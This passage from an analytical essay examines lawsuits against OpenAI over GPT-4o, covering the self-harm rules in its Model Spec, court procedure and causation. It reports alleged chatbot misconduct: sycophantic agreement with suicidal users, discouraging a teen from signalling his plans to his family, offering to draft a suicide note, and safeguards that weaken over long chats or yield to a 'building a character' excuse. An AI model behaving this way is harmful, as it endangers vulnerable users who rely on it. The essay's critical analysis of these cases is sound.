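The reversal matters because it makes a criticism from after the launch look like a warning that OpenAI ignored before it. Leike probably objected to the company's priorities in private before 13 May, since he described a long disagreement with its leaders. An email or meeting record of an objection to GPT-4o would be important evidence, but his public thread can't replace such a record.

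Carrier and Lines also use several quotations from other periods in their account of the GPT-4o launch:

- They quote a tester who called a reduction in testing time "reckless", and present the person as involved in testing GPT-4o. Their source is the Financial Times article of April 2025, in which current testers were discussing later models.
- They write that Altman "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches, directly after describing the departures of May 2024. Their source is a Bloomberg article from November 2023.

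These quotations are evidence that people complained about haste at OpenAI both before and after GPT-4o, which supports the pressure claim. But they aren't evidence about the launch that Carrier and Lines attach them to.

The Raines' evidence of sycophancy has a similar problem. To show that OpenAI built GPT-4o to flatter people, they quote the company's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it began rolling out on 24 April 2025, thirteen days after Adam died. Lines quotes the same admission, although his suicide attempt came almost a month before the update. Florida uses it too, PPC Land reports. Altman's remark that the "last couple" of updates were too sycophantic would have supported the Raines and Lines better, because the earlier of those two updates was in late March, but it still covers only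 the last weeks of a months-long relationship with ChatGPT.

The shared passages are often nearly identical. The Carrier and Lines complaints, which have lawyers in common, each describe the launch in six consecutive paragraphs that differ mainly in the name of the person harmed, so the second complaint adds nothing to the first on this subject. But Adam Raine, Alice Carrier and Michael Lines had separate conversations with ChatGPT, so each set of chat logs is new evidence of how it could behave. The Carrier and Lines complaints also cite testimony from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Altman, which is sworn but was not given in these cases.

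### What OpenAI's rules on self-harm said

The Raines' best-documented allegation about OpenAI's decisions is that the company twice weakened its instructions for conversations about suicide. OpenAI published the instructions, so the allegation doesn't depend on Leike or an anonymous employee. The change was real, but the Raines overstate it.

OpenAI used the oldest text, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* (July 2022), in fine-tuning ChatGPT. It published the first draft of the Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), on 8 May 2024, five days before the GPT-4o launch. It published a revised version, *Model Spec* (2025), on 12 February 2025, two months before Adam's death.

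| | July 2022 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with self-harm | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm", as a rule that users can't override | The same words, again at a level that users can't override |
| Users who describe distress | No separate instruction in the passage the Raines quote | Let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources | The same approach in more detail, with sample phrases |
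| Leaving the conversation | A brief refusal such as "I can't answer that" | "Should not change or quit the conversation" | "Should never change or quit the conversation" |
| How the Raines describe it | A categorical ban on any discussion of suicide | Removal of that ban | Removal of self-harm from the disallowed topics |

The Raines read the 2022 guidelines as requiring a refusal whenever someone mentioned suicide, but the passage they quote covers only users who "request certain kinds of inappropriate content". Fortune (2023) described it the same way at the time. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal isn't asking for content that promotes self-harm. Still, the word "depicts" is broad enough to make some cases unclear, and a cautious trainer might well have refused both kinds of message.

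Alice Carrier's chat logs suggest that ChatGPT did not follow the rule as the Raines, plaintiffs in another lawsuit, read it. In March 2024, two months before the first Model Spec, Carrier asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. According to her mother's complaint, it "appropriately encouraged" her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline and consider therapy. When she wrote that she wanted to die, it urged her to seek immediate help. This is one user's experience, but it is hard to reconcile with a categorical refusal that lasted until May 2024.

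In May 2024 OpenAI did adopt a different public approach to people in distress. But it kept a firm ban on helping with self-harm, and gave a request for suicide methods as an example of what to refuse. The Raines allege that OpenAI included this ban "only after" instructing ChatGPT to stay in the conversation, and *News Alert* calls the ban a secondary directive. In the published document, however, the ban appears first, among the rules, and the instruction to stay appears later, among the defaults, which rank below rules. The Raines' quotation of the instruction to stay ends just before a sentence that refers readers back to the ban.

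They also allege that the rush to launch GPT-4o produced contradictory rules, which required ChatGPT to assume good intentions and forbade it to ask what users meant. In the May 2024 document, OpenAI told the model to assume the best of users, but also to ask clarifying questions when a request was "markedly unclear". The February 2025 version comes closer to the alleged prohibition. In a note on a question about a bomb, OpenAI wrote that the assistant shouldn't ask questions to decide whether to refuse. That version came nine months after the launch, so the launch deadline can't have produced the note.

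The February changes are the stronger part of the Raines' case. In 2024, the self-harm ban was under the heading of information hazards. OpenAI then created a list of disallowed content that included information hazards, but moved the self-harm ban to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". It also changed "should not change or quit" to "should never". A reader could reasonably read these changes as OpenAI becoming less strict about self-harm and more insistent that the chatbot keep talking.

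Yet the wording of the ban did not change. *News Alert* describes the ban as downgraded to taking care in risky situations, but that phrase is only the heading. OpenAI gave the ban "platform" authority, its highest level. The instruction never to leave had only "user" authority, so the ban was supposed to take priority when the two conflicted. The worst replies quoted by the Raines broke OpenAI's published rules, so the rules alone can't explain them.

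It is also unclear when either document began to affect ChatGPT. The Raines write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" the model in May 2024, but OpenAI stated in that month's Model Spec that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form". Parts of the Spec came from documents already in use, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described it as guidance for the researchers and trainers who would shape later models. The instruction to stay might therefore have existed before 8 May or taken effect well after it. In February 2025 OpenAI was training models on the Spec's principles but warned that the models in its products did "not yet fully reflect" them.

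That uncertainty weakens the Raines' claim that Adam's use soared because of the February revision. They report that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. But they also allege that ChatGPT had begun giving him dangerous information by January, before OpenAI published the revision.

The Raines' argument is more persuasive if the problem was how the instructions worked together in practice. In both versions, OpenAI's examples of bad replies to a suicidal user include changing the subject and briefly referring the person to a hotline. Trainers who followed those examples would have taught the model that backing away was a mistake. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. Telling a model never to leave a conversation is therefore dangerous, even if a stricter rule forbids it to help with self-harm. OpenAI has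 not disclosed whether it knew of that weakness when it wrote either version.

### Should a chatbot stay in the conversation?

The instruction to stay may have an innocent explanation. Crisis-line workers listen without judgement, try to keep a suicidal caller talking and help them reach safety. A flat "I can't answer that" could leave a frightened person feeling rejected. On this reading, OpenAI replaced a crude refusal with something closer to good care, and the Raines are wrong to see the change as a way of increasing use.

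Three later statements by OpenAI fit this reading, because in each the company treats refusing a request as compatible with continuing to talk to the person. In August 2025, it wrote that it trained ChatGPT to refuse to help people hurt themselves while acknowledging their feelings and steering them towards help, and that it was working with more than 90 physicians. That October, it said ChatGPT could be "a supportive space" and guide people to friends, family or professionals, and that mental-health experts had helped improve its replies. In another post, it described training the model to refuse a dangerous request, calm the situation and guide the user to support.

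More than 170 clinicians contributed to the October work and reviewed over 1,800 replies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. In expert evaluations, GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. This is evidence that a model can improve without returning to flat refusals. It also means that, in the judgement of OpenAI's own experts, GPT-4o had handled these conversations much worse than it could have.

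The clinicians' involvement is weaker evidence of what OpenAI was thinking in May 2024. The company's announcement of the first Model Spec mentioned "inputs from domain experts" but identified no mental-health specialists. A company can adopt a policy for commercial reasons and later find good clinical ones, or have both from the start.

In an open letter of 17 September 2025, which the Raines quote, other clinicians instead recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and can't provide the support the person needs, and then direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. The February 2025 Model Spec classes a rather similar reply as a violation. In that reply, the assistant says that it isn't a therapist and gives a hotline number. But the letter, as the Raines quote it, asks for an immediate handover to people rather than the bare refusal of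 2022.

The comparison with a crisis line also has limits. A trained worker can judge how much danger a caller is in, consult a supervisor and send help in an emergency. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that ChatGPT did none of this and that OpenAI alerted nobody. She also alleges that when Alice rejected crisis lines, GPT-4o stopped recommending them and echoed her criticisms. A good counsellor would have acknowledged a bad experience with a hotline and kept looking for help that Alice would accept. If the logs are as her mother describes, GPT-4o's main fault in that exchange was agreeing with Alice, and a rule about staying or leaving would not have fixed it.

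OpenAI's instruction that its models stay with people in crisis is weak evidence that it chose engagement over safety, because a company that had taken good clinical advice might have written a very similar one. The lack of testing counts more against OpenAI. It gave the instruction in May 2024, but its dedicated tests of mental-health conversations were still not available when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The override claim requires a missing safety step of this kind. The complaints don't yet show that anyone at OpenAI asked for such a test before GPT-4o launched, or that a deadline was the reason it didn't exist.

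## What can a complaint establish, and what can it not?

A complaint establishes that someone has sued, what they say happened and which legal wrongs they allege, but not that their account is true. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, overrode a safety objection or caused anyone's death. The lawsuits may still produce excellent evidence about the warning that products came before safety, through the internal documents and sworn testimony that the plaintiffs obtain, though even a verdict against OpenAI might not test that warning.

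### What a lawyer's signature promises

California does not normally require plaintiffs to swear to a complaint. Under section 128.7 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign the complaint, but it "need not be verified or accompanied by affidavit" (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023).

A lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual allegations have evidence behind them, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes' *Fight Frivolous Filings*. The section also permits allegations that are likely to have evidence behind them after further investigation, if the complaint identifies them. A judge can punish a lawyer who breaks these rules and make them pay the other side's costs. But the lawyer usually gets 21 days to withdraw the offending passage first,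 so the threat mainly deters lawyers from inventing allegations and does little to stop them from being optimistic about what they can prove.

Allegations on information and belief depend on this leeway. The plaintiff needs only some information that leads them to think the allegation is true. This is reasonable because a family that has lost a child has no access to a company's emails, and requiring those emails before the family could sue would protect the companies that kept their secrets best. So the Raines could properly allege that Altman overruled safety staff without having a witness, as long as they had some basis for believing it. A reader can't tell from the phrase "on information and belief" how good that basis was.

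Altman's failure to sue for defamation over the complaint is no evidence that it is accurate, because he almost certainly couldn't have sued. Section 47(b) of California's Civil Code gives people an absolute privilege for what they say in court proceedings, even statements they know to be false, if the statements have some connection to the case. Without this privilege, rich defendants could frighten off plaintiffs by threatening to sue them back. A defendant who wins may later sue for malicious prosecution, but must show that the original case had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff brought it out of malice. The privilege generally doesn't protect a lawyer who repeats the accusation at a press conference.

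OpenAI's replies in court deserve the same caution. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported on a November 2025 filing in which the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death, a position it had yet to prove.

When a complaint quotes a public document, anyone can check the quotation against the original. Comparing the Raines' complaint with the Model Spec on OpenAI's website showed that they had quoted the instruction to stay in the conversation accurately but had overstated how strict the earlier rules were. Chat logs are harder to check, because the public sees only the extracts that lawyers choose. OpenAI relies on the same logs as the Raines and says that a full reading supports its side. Checking either side's account requires the complete logs.

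### From complaint to verdict

People often mistake a ruling at one stage of a California civil case for a decision that belongs to a later stage.

| Stage | What the judge or jury decides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Nothing | Everything that the parties dispute |
| Demurrer | Whether the allegations would break the law if they were true | Whether they are true |
| Discovery | Which documents and answers each side must hand over | What those documents and answers prove |
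| Summary judgment | Whether the evidence leaves a real dispute for a trial | Who is right, if there is a real dispute |
| Trial | Whether the plaintiff has proved each part of each claim | Anything that the claims did not require the jury to answer |
| Settlement | Usually nothing | Whatever the parties still disputed |

A demurrer is a defendant's argument that the plaintiff should lose even if every factual allegation is true. The judge therefore assumes the allegations are true, but not that the plaintiff's legal conclusions are right. If a document attached to the complaint contradicts an allegation, the judge relies on the document instead.

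*Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a ruling from San Diego, shows how little a ruling on a demurrer can settle. The plaintiffs alleged that Uber's app was a "product", and Judge Marcella McLaughlin had to accept that as true. She overruled the demurrer, so the case could continue, and left the evidence for summary judgment or trial. If a judge overrules a demurrer in one of the ChatGPT cases, the judge will have decided only that the plaintiffs have described a legal wrong, though headlines will probably report a defeat for OpenAI. If OpenAI wins its demurrer, that won't vindicate its conduct either, because the judge will have assumed that the allegations are true and found that the law offers no remedy.

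In discovery, each side can demand documents, send written questions and take depositions, in which witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. When the first group of plaintiffs asked for their cases to go before one judge, they predicted "terabytes of electronically stored data" and depositions of numerous company employees. Discovery is the stage most likely to test the override claim. But companies often persuade judges to keep sensitive material confidential, so the public may learn what the plaintiffs find much later, or never.

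After both sides have gathered evidence, either can ask for summary judgment, arguing that no trial is necessary because the other side cannot prove something essential. Belief is no longer enough at this stage, since witnesses must state facts they know personally. If the Raines still had only their belief that Altman overruled his staff, the allegation would fail. The judge doesn't decide which witnesses to trust, and resolves doubts in favour of the party opposing the motion, so a plaintiff who survives it has shown only that a reasonable jury could agree with them. The judge could also end the case in OpenAI's favour without considering how it had tested the model, if a plaintiff couldn't show that ChatGPT had caused an injury.

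At trial, a jury decides the facts, usually by asking whether each is more likely true than not. How much a verdict would reveal about OpenAI's priorities depends on the claim. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, reports that the Raines argue ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. This is a strict liability claim, which means a manufacturer is responsible for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful. The Raines could win on this claim without the jury considering why OpenAI launched GPT-4o when it did.

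Negligence is closer to the warning, because the jury must decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. But a company can be careless without putting a deadline first. The closest match is a finding that would justify punitive damages. In California, that requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a despicable and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A company has to pay these damages only if an officer, director or senior manager acted that way or approved it. A jury that made that finding about the May 2024 launch would come close to finding the override claim true, though it would not necessarily have decided that commercial pressure was the reason.

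### Where the California cases stand

The plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 soon asked California's courts to coordinate eight cases, including the Raines'. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) of 3 February, by which time there were twelve cases. The coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, puts cases that share many questions before one judge, who can manage discovery once and avoid contradictory rulings. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and must still prove their own injury, because the proceeding is not a class action.

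OpenAI supported coordination, but Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a man's killing of his mother in Connecticut. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Coordination therefore delayed the Raines, who had sued first, though it may save time for later plaintiffs.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding, in which Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that about two dozen cases could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), which also reported that the litigation could last for years. In early August, Schulman approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering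 committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 cases by 1 December. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date by then.

The eight states' suits of October 2026 are not part of JCCP 5431. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. It also reports five new private complaints from the same week. The number of lawsuits will probably keep rising regardless of their merits, because each new case is easier to prepare than the last and a lead lawyer is already in place to run it.

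### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

The main legal dispute in JCCP 5431 is whether ChatGPT counts as a product, because strict liability applies to products and generally not to services. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, and that a bad design choice is a product defect.

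Courts have disagreed about similar technology:

- In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook, which connects its users, was more like a service.
- In a large federal case about social media addiction, also from 2023, the judge refused to classify whole platforms and asked instead whether each disputed feature was like a product.
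- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a suit over a teenager's death by suicide after he used the chatbot app Character.AI. The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that product liability covers neither services nor "intangible content and ideas", as slides from George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) record. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design features.

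*Garcia* is the closest of these to the ChatGPT cases, but it doesn't bind a California court. Considering each feature separately seems the most sensible approach, since OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT's memory, while one sentence of bad advice looks more like the content of a book. But the plaintiffs' injuries allegedly came from sentences. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that developers cannot say precisely why a model produces certain words rather than others. Lawyers may therefore struggle to connect a particular reply to a particular design decision. They could try to show that a different reward signal or an extra safeguard would have prevented the reply, but they need discovery to do that.

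Winning this argument would not end the litigation against OpenAI. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), another coordinated proceeding, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims on demurrer but let a negligence claim proceed. The same result here might help anyone who wants to test the departing researchers' warning, because the plaintiffs would then have to focus on whether OpenAI had been careful.

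### A defeat that settled nothing about OpenAI's conduct

In April 2026 a federal judge ruled against OpenAI in a case about two deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that he had spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o and that it confirmed his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, and that case is now part of JCCP 5431. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court, alleging that OpenAI had "rushed through or ignored" safety protocols before launching GPT-4o.

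OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is already handling much the same dispute. On 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg refused. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, because Adams's death and Soelberg's suicide raised different questions about causation and which risks OpenAI knew of. He also criticised OpenAI's lawyers for repeatedly misstating the law.

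That was a defeat, but only over which courts would hear the dispute. Seeborg wrote of "whether" the model encouraged delusions, leaving the question open, and his five-page ruling decided nothing about the alleged rush. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* both explained the doctrine properly, but their headlines suggested a ruling on the substance. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Lyons, accurately lists the case on its website as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but most people would take that to mean the judge had examined the claims and found them sound. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) has a clearer headline.

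Seeborg would presumably have ruled the same way whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for a week or a year, so the ruling isn't evidence for or against the override claim.

### Could the plaintiffs use OpenAI's own posts?

The plaintiffs can probably present OpenAI's explanations of the April 2025 update to a jury. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, but California makes an exception when a party's own statement is used against it. The exception covers OpenAI's website posts and also Altman's remarks on X, since he is a defendant too. The plaintiffs would still have to convince a judge that the statements are relevant, which could be difficult in the Raines' case because OpenAI released the update after Adam's death.

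Only the plaintiffs can use this exception to offer OpenAI's posts as evidence. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but it couldn't normally offer its own post to prove that. It would have to call a witness with first-hand knowledge, whom the plaintiffs could then question about the Slack channel. But if the plaintiffs read out only the damaging part of a post, OpenAI could ask the judge to let the jury hear the rest of what it wrote on the subject.

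Leike's thread is harder to use as evidence. He posted it after resigning, so it isn't a statement by OpenAI. The anonymous complaints in the Washington Post aren't statements by OpenAI either. The plaintiffs could perhaps use the thread to show that OpenAI knew of the criticism from 17 May 2024 onwards. To prove his claim that safety had taken a back seat, which is the most quoted sentence in the dispute, they would normally need Leike to testify.

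### Improvements that came too late

OpenAI has announced many safety improvements since the deaths. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to strengthen, including easier access to emergency services. Readers may naturally ask why a company that could add a safeguard in August had not done so in April.

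California law limits how plaintiffs can use that argument. Under Section 1151 of the Evidence Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, evidence that a defendant later took precautions that would have made an event less likely is "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event." The main reason, as Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence* explains, is that courts don't want to discourage people from making their property safer by treating each repair as an admission of fault. Later repairs are also weak evidence of earlier carelessness, because a careful owner would learn from an accident too. Plaintiffs can sometimes introduce them for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness who says that a safeguard was impossible.

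In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California held that section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability. The case concerned a vehicle with an aluminium gearbox, which the manufacturer began making from iron after the accident. The court reasoned that the section mentions only negligence and culpable conduct, and strict liability requires proof of neither. It also thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous part unchanged, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence.

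Whether ChatGPT is a product affects the evidence as well as the claims. If Schulman treats it as a product, the plaintiffs can use OpenAI's later safeguards to argue that GPT-4o had a defective design. If he treats it as a service and dismisses the strict liability claims, section 1151 would bar them from using those safeguards to prove negligence. Lyons faces a stricter rule in federal court, where Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence excludes later improvements even as proof that a product was defective.

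Section 1151 covers only measures taken after the injury. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, so the section could apply to OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update on 28 April. Suzanne Adams died that August, after the withdrawal, so her estate's lawyers could use the withdrawal to argue that OpenAI already knew how dangerous a flattering model could be.

These rules don't bind a reader who is trying to work out what happened. An improvement that a jury never hears about is still a fact, and a newspaper's anonymous source may still be right. But the reasons for the rules also apply outside court. An accusation deserves less weight when nobody has questioned the person making it, and a repair is not necessarily an admission.

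### What a settlement would reveal

Many civil cases end in settlements, including the first important chatbot case, *Garcia*. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which later brought the seven suits against OpenAI, filed it in October 2024 against Character.AI, its founders and Google. They described it as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. In May 2025 Judge Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several other families' cases. They did not disclose the terms, and their court filings contained no admission of liability.

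The settlement shows that the companies preferred paying, or whatever else they agreed to, over continuing. It came after Conway had rejected their main attempt to end the case early, which raised both the cost of fighting and the chance of losing. But it doesn't show that they expected to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces a 10 percent chance of a $50 million verdict and would spend $3 million defending itself. Its expected cost is

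0.10 × $50 million + $3 million = $8 million

so it would save money by settling for anything less than $8 million, although it is 90 percent sure of winning. It might pay still more to avoid bad publicity or to keep its emails private. On the other hand, a company facing 33 cases has a reason to resist the first one, since a generous payment would attract others. California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a settlement offer to prove that the defendant was at fault, partly because innocent defendants also make them.

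The greater loss to public knowledge is the evidence that a settlement can keep hidden. If OpenAI settled before trial, its managers might never have to explain in open court why they released GPT-4o when they did, and the documents that the plaintiffs had obtained could stay confidential. The parties can agree to disclose documents, as American tobacco companies did in their 1998 settlement with the states, which required them to put millions of internal documents online. State attorneys general are in a better position to demand this than a grieving family that needs the case to end.

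### What a complaint is worth in numbers

The following probabilities are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the override claim is 50 percent likely to be true. Lawyers would very probably allege an override if there had been one, say nine times in ten, but they would also allege it say eight times in ten if there hadn't, because Leike's thread and the Post's article were available either way. The table compares the complaint with other evidence the litigation might produce, starting from 50 percent each time.

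| Evidence | Probability if the override claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint alleges an override | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| The judge overrules a demurrer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| Discovery produces an email overriding a safety objection | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |
| Full discovery produces no such email | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 42% |

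The complaint barely changes the estimate, while the email multiplies the odds by ten. Such an email would probably not exist even if the claim were true, but it is strong evidence because it would be far rarer if the claim were false. Failing to find one would lower the probability only moderately, since people sometimes override objections in meetings and leave no record.

Treating the lawsuits as independent evidence can be badly misleading, because many of the complaints take their account of the launch from the same few articles. If one complaint multiplies the odds by 1.125, it raises an even chance to 53 percent. Thirty-three independent complaints, one for each case in JCCP 5431, would raise it to 98 percent, or odds of about 49 to 1. But if 32 of them merely repeat the first, the probability is still 53 percent.

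## Did GPT-4o cause the harms alleged?

GPT-4o may well have contributed to some of the deaths and breakdowns in the lawsuits, but nobody has proved it. The version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 can't have contributed to the best-known death, because Adam Raine died before its release. Good experimental evidence now shows that flattering chatbots can distort people's judgement. The evidence that they drive people to suicide or psychosis consists mostly of individual histories, which can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

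### Who could have used the withdrawn update?

OpenAI began releasing the April 2025 update on 24 April and had finished withdrawing it by about 29 April, so nobody had it for more than about six days.

| Person | What happened | Date | Could the update have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Lines | A suicide attempt, which he survived | March 2025 | No, OpenAI had not released it |
| Adam Raine | Death by suicide | 11 April 2025 | No, he died 13 days before its release |
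| Alice Carrier | Death by suicide | July 2025 | Only through conversations at least two months earlier |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself | 5 August 2025 | Only through conversations more than three months earlier |

Carrier had confided in ChatGPT since at least March 2024, so she may have used the update. But a plaintiff who blamed the update for a later death would have to point to messages from those few days and explain why their effect lasted for months.

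The versions before and after the update matter more. According to the New York Times, OpenAI withdrew the update and went back to a late-March version, one of the two that Altman had just called too sycophantic. If that is right, Adam used that same version for roughly his last two weeks.

Researchers have also measured sycophancy in GPT-4o outside the withdrawn update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and ten other models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a quarrel and other users had judged that person to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases. The researchers then built experiments around four such quarrels in which GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Results labelled only "GPT-4o" can't show how sycophantic the model was in a particular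 month, but they make it unlikely that the problem was confined to six days in April.

The withdrawal is still relevant to Adam's case because OpenAI admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. The versions Adam had used since September 2024 were therefore almost certainly released without one too. On 2 May, three weeks after his death, OpenAI added that people's use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" had not been "a primary focus" a year earlier. These admissions bear on whether OpenAI was careful, which is a separate question from whether any carelessness caused a death.

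### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death "a tragedy" but said that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI said Adam told ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before first using it. It said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It also said that in his last weeks he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people in his life for help and they had ignored him.

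OpenAI's filing also attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, 1001rss' copy of an NBC News report. OpenAI's terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbade anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, or to get around its safeguards. OpenAI cited a clause in which users accept that they rely on the chatbot at their "sole risk". It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that largely shields online platforms from liability for content they carry. Courts have not settled whether that law covers AI.

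The Raines' lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement that 1001rss reproduced, he said that OpenAI had ignored the evidence of rushed testing and of changes to the Model Spec. He also said OpenAI could not explain Adam's last hours, when, Edelson said, the chatbot encouraged him and offered to draft a suicide note. He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

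The argument from the terms of use is a poor explanation of what caused Adam's death. A breach might reduce OpenAI's legal responsibility, but it would not make ChatGPT's replies less influential. Blaming the death on how Adam used the chatbot comes close to conceding that his use of it mattered, though lawyers often make such arguments as a fallback without accepting the premise.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are a much better argument, and his parents' account is partly consistent with it. In the *First Amended Complaint*, they say he told ChatGPT in late 2024 about loneliness, anxiety and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. They also write that he "brought his thoughts of self-harm and suicide to ChatGPT", which implies that he already had them. That history put him at higher risk with or without a chatbot, but it also made him the kind of user whom a bad reply could hurt most,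 so it makes both sides' explanations more plausible.

The family's best evidence of causation is an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. The Raines say ChatGPT urged him not to, and offered the conversation as "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the extract fairly represents the exchange, ChatGPT discouraged a step that might have led his family to intervene. That makes it awkward for OpenAI to blame others for failing to respond to his "obvious signs of distress".

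The sides also differ over how often ChatGPT told Adam to get help. Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that a Washington Post analysis of account data from the family's lawyers found 74 warnings against suicide. OpenAI's higher figure may include suggestions that he talk to a friend or relative. His parents say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". OpenAI treats this as circumvention, but a safeguard is weak if a 16-year-old can get past it with a one-line excuse.

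OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of the chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, the company wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

OpenAI also told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before its release. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published record, which shows that GPT-4o got full marks on a self-harm test that was too easy, and that dedicated mental-health tests came more than a year later.

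### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

ChatGPT could have referred Adam to a hotline a hundred times and still given him dangerous replies. On 26 August 2025, the day his parents sued, OpenAI described this pattern as a known weakness. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but might eventually give an answer that broke its safeguards after many messages, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

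OpenAI did not explain why. A likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, but developers have trained and tested it mostly on short conversations. After hundreds of warm, agreeable replies, the model is likely to produce another. OpenAI also admitted that its automatic blocking had sometimes let through content it should have stopped, usually because the software rated the content as less serious than it was.

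This is the company's most useful admission for the harm claim, because it identifies a way ChatGPT could fail the people who relied on it most. But OpenAI was describing a general weakness, and it did not publish how often the failure occurred or acknowledge that it had happened to Adam. The company was still working on the problem in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up over time.

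### What a jury must decide, and what a scientist would ask

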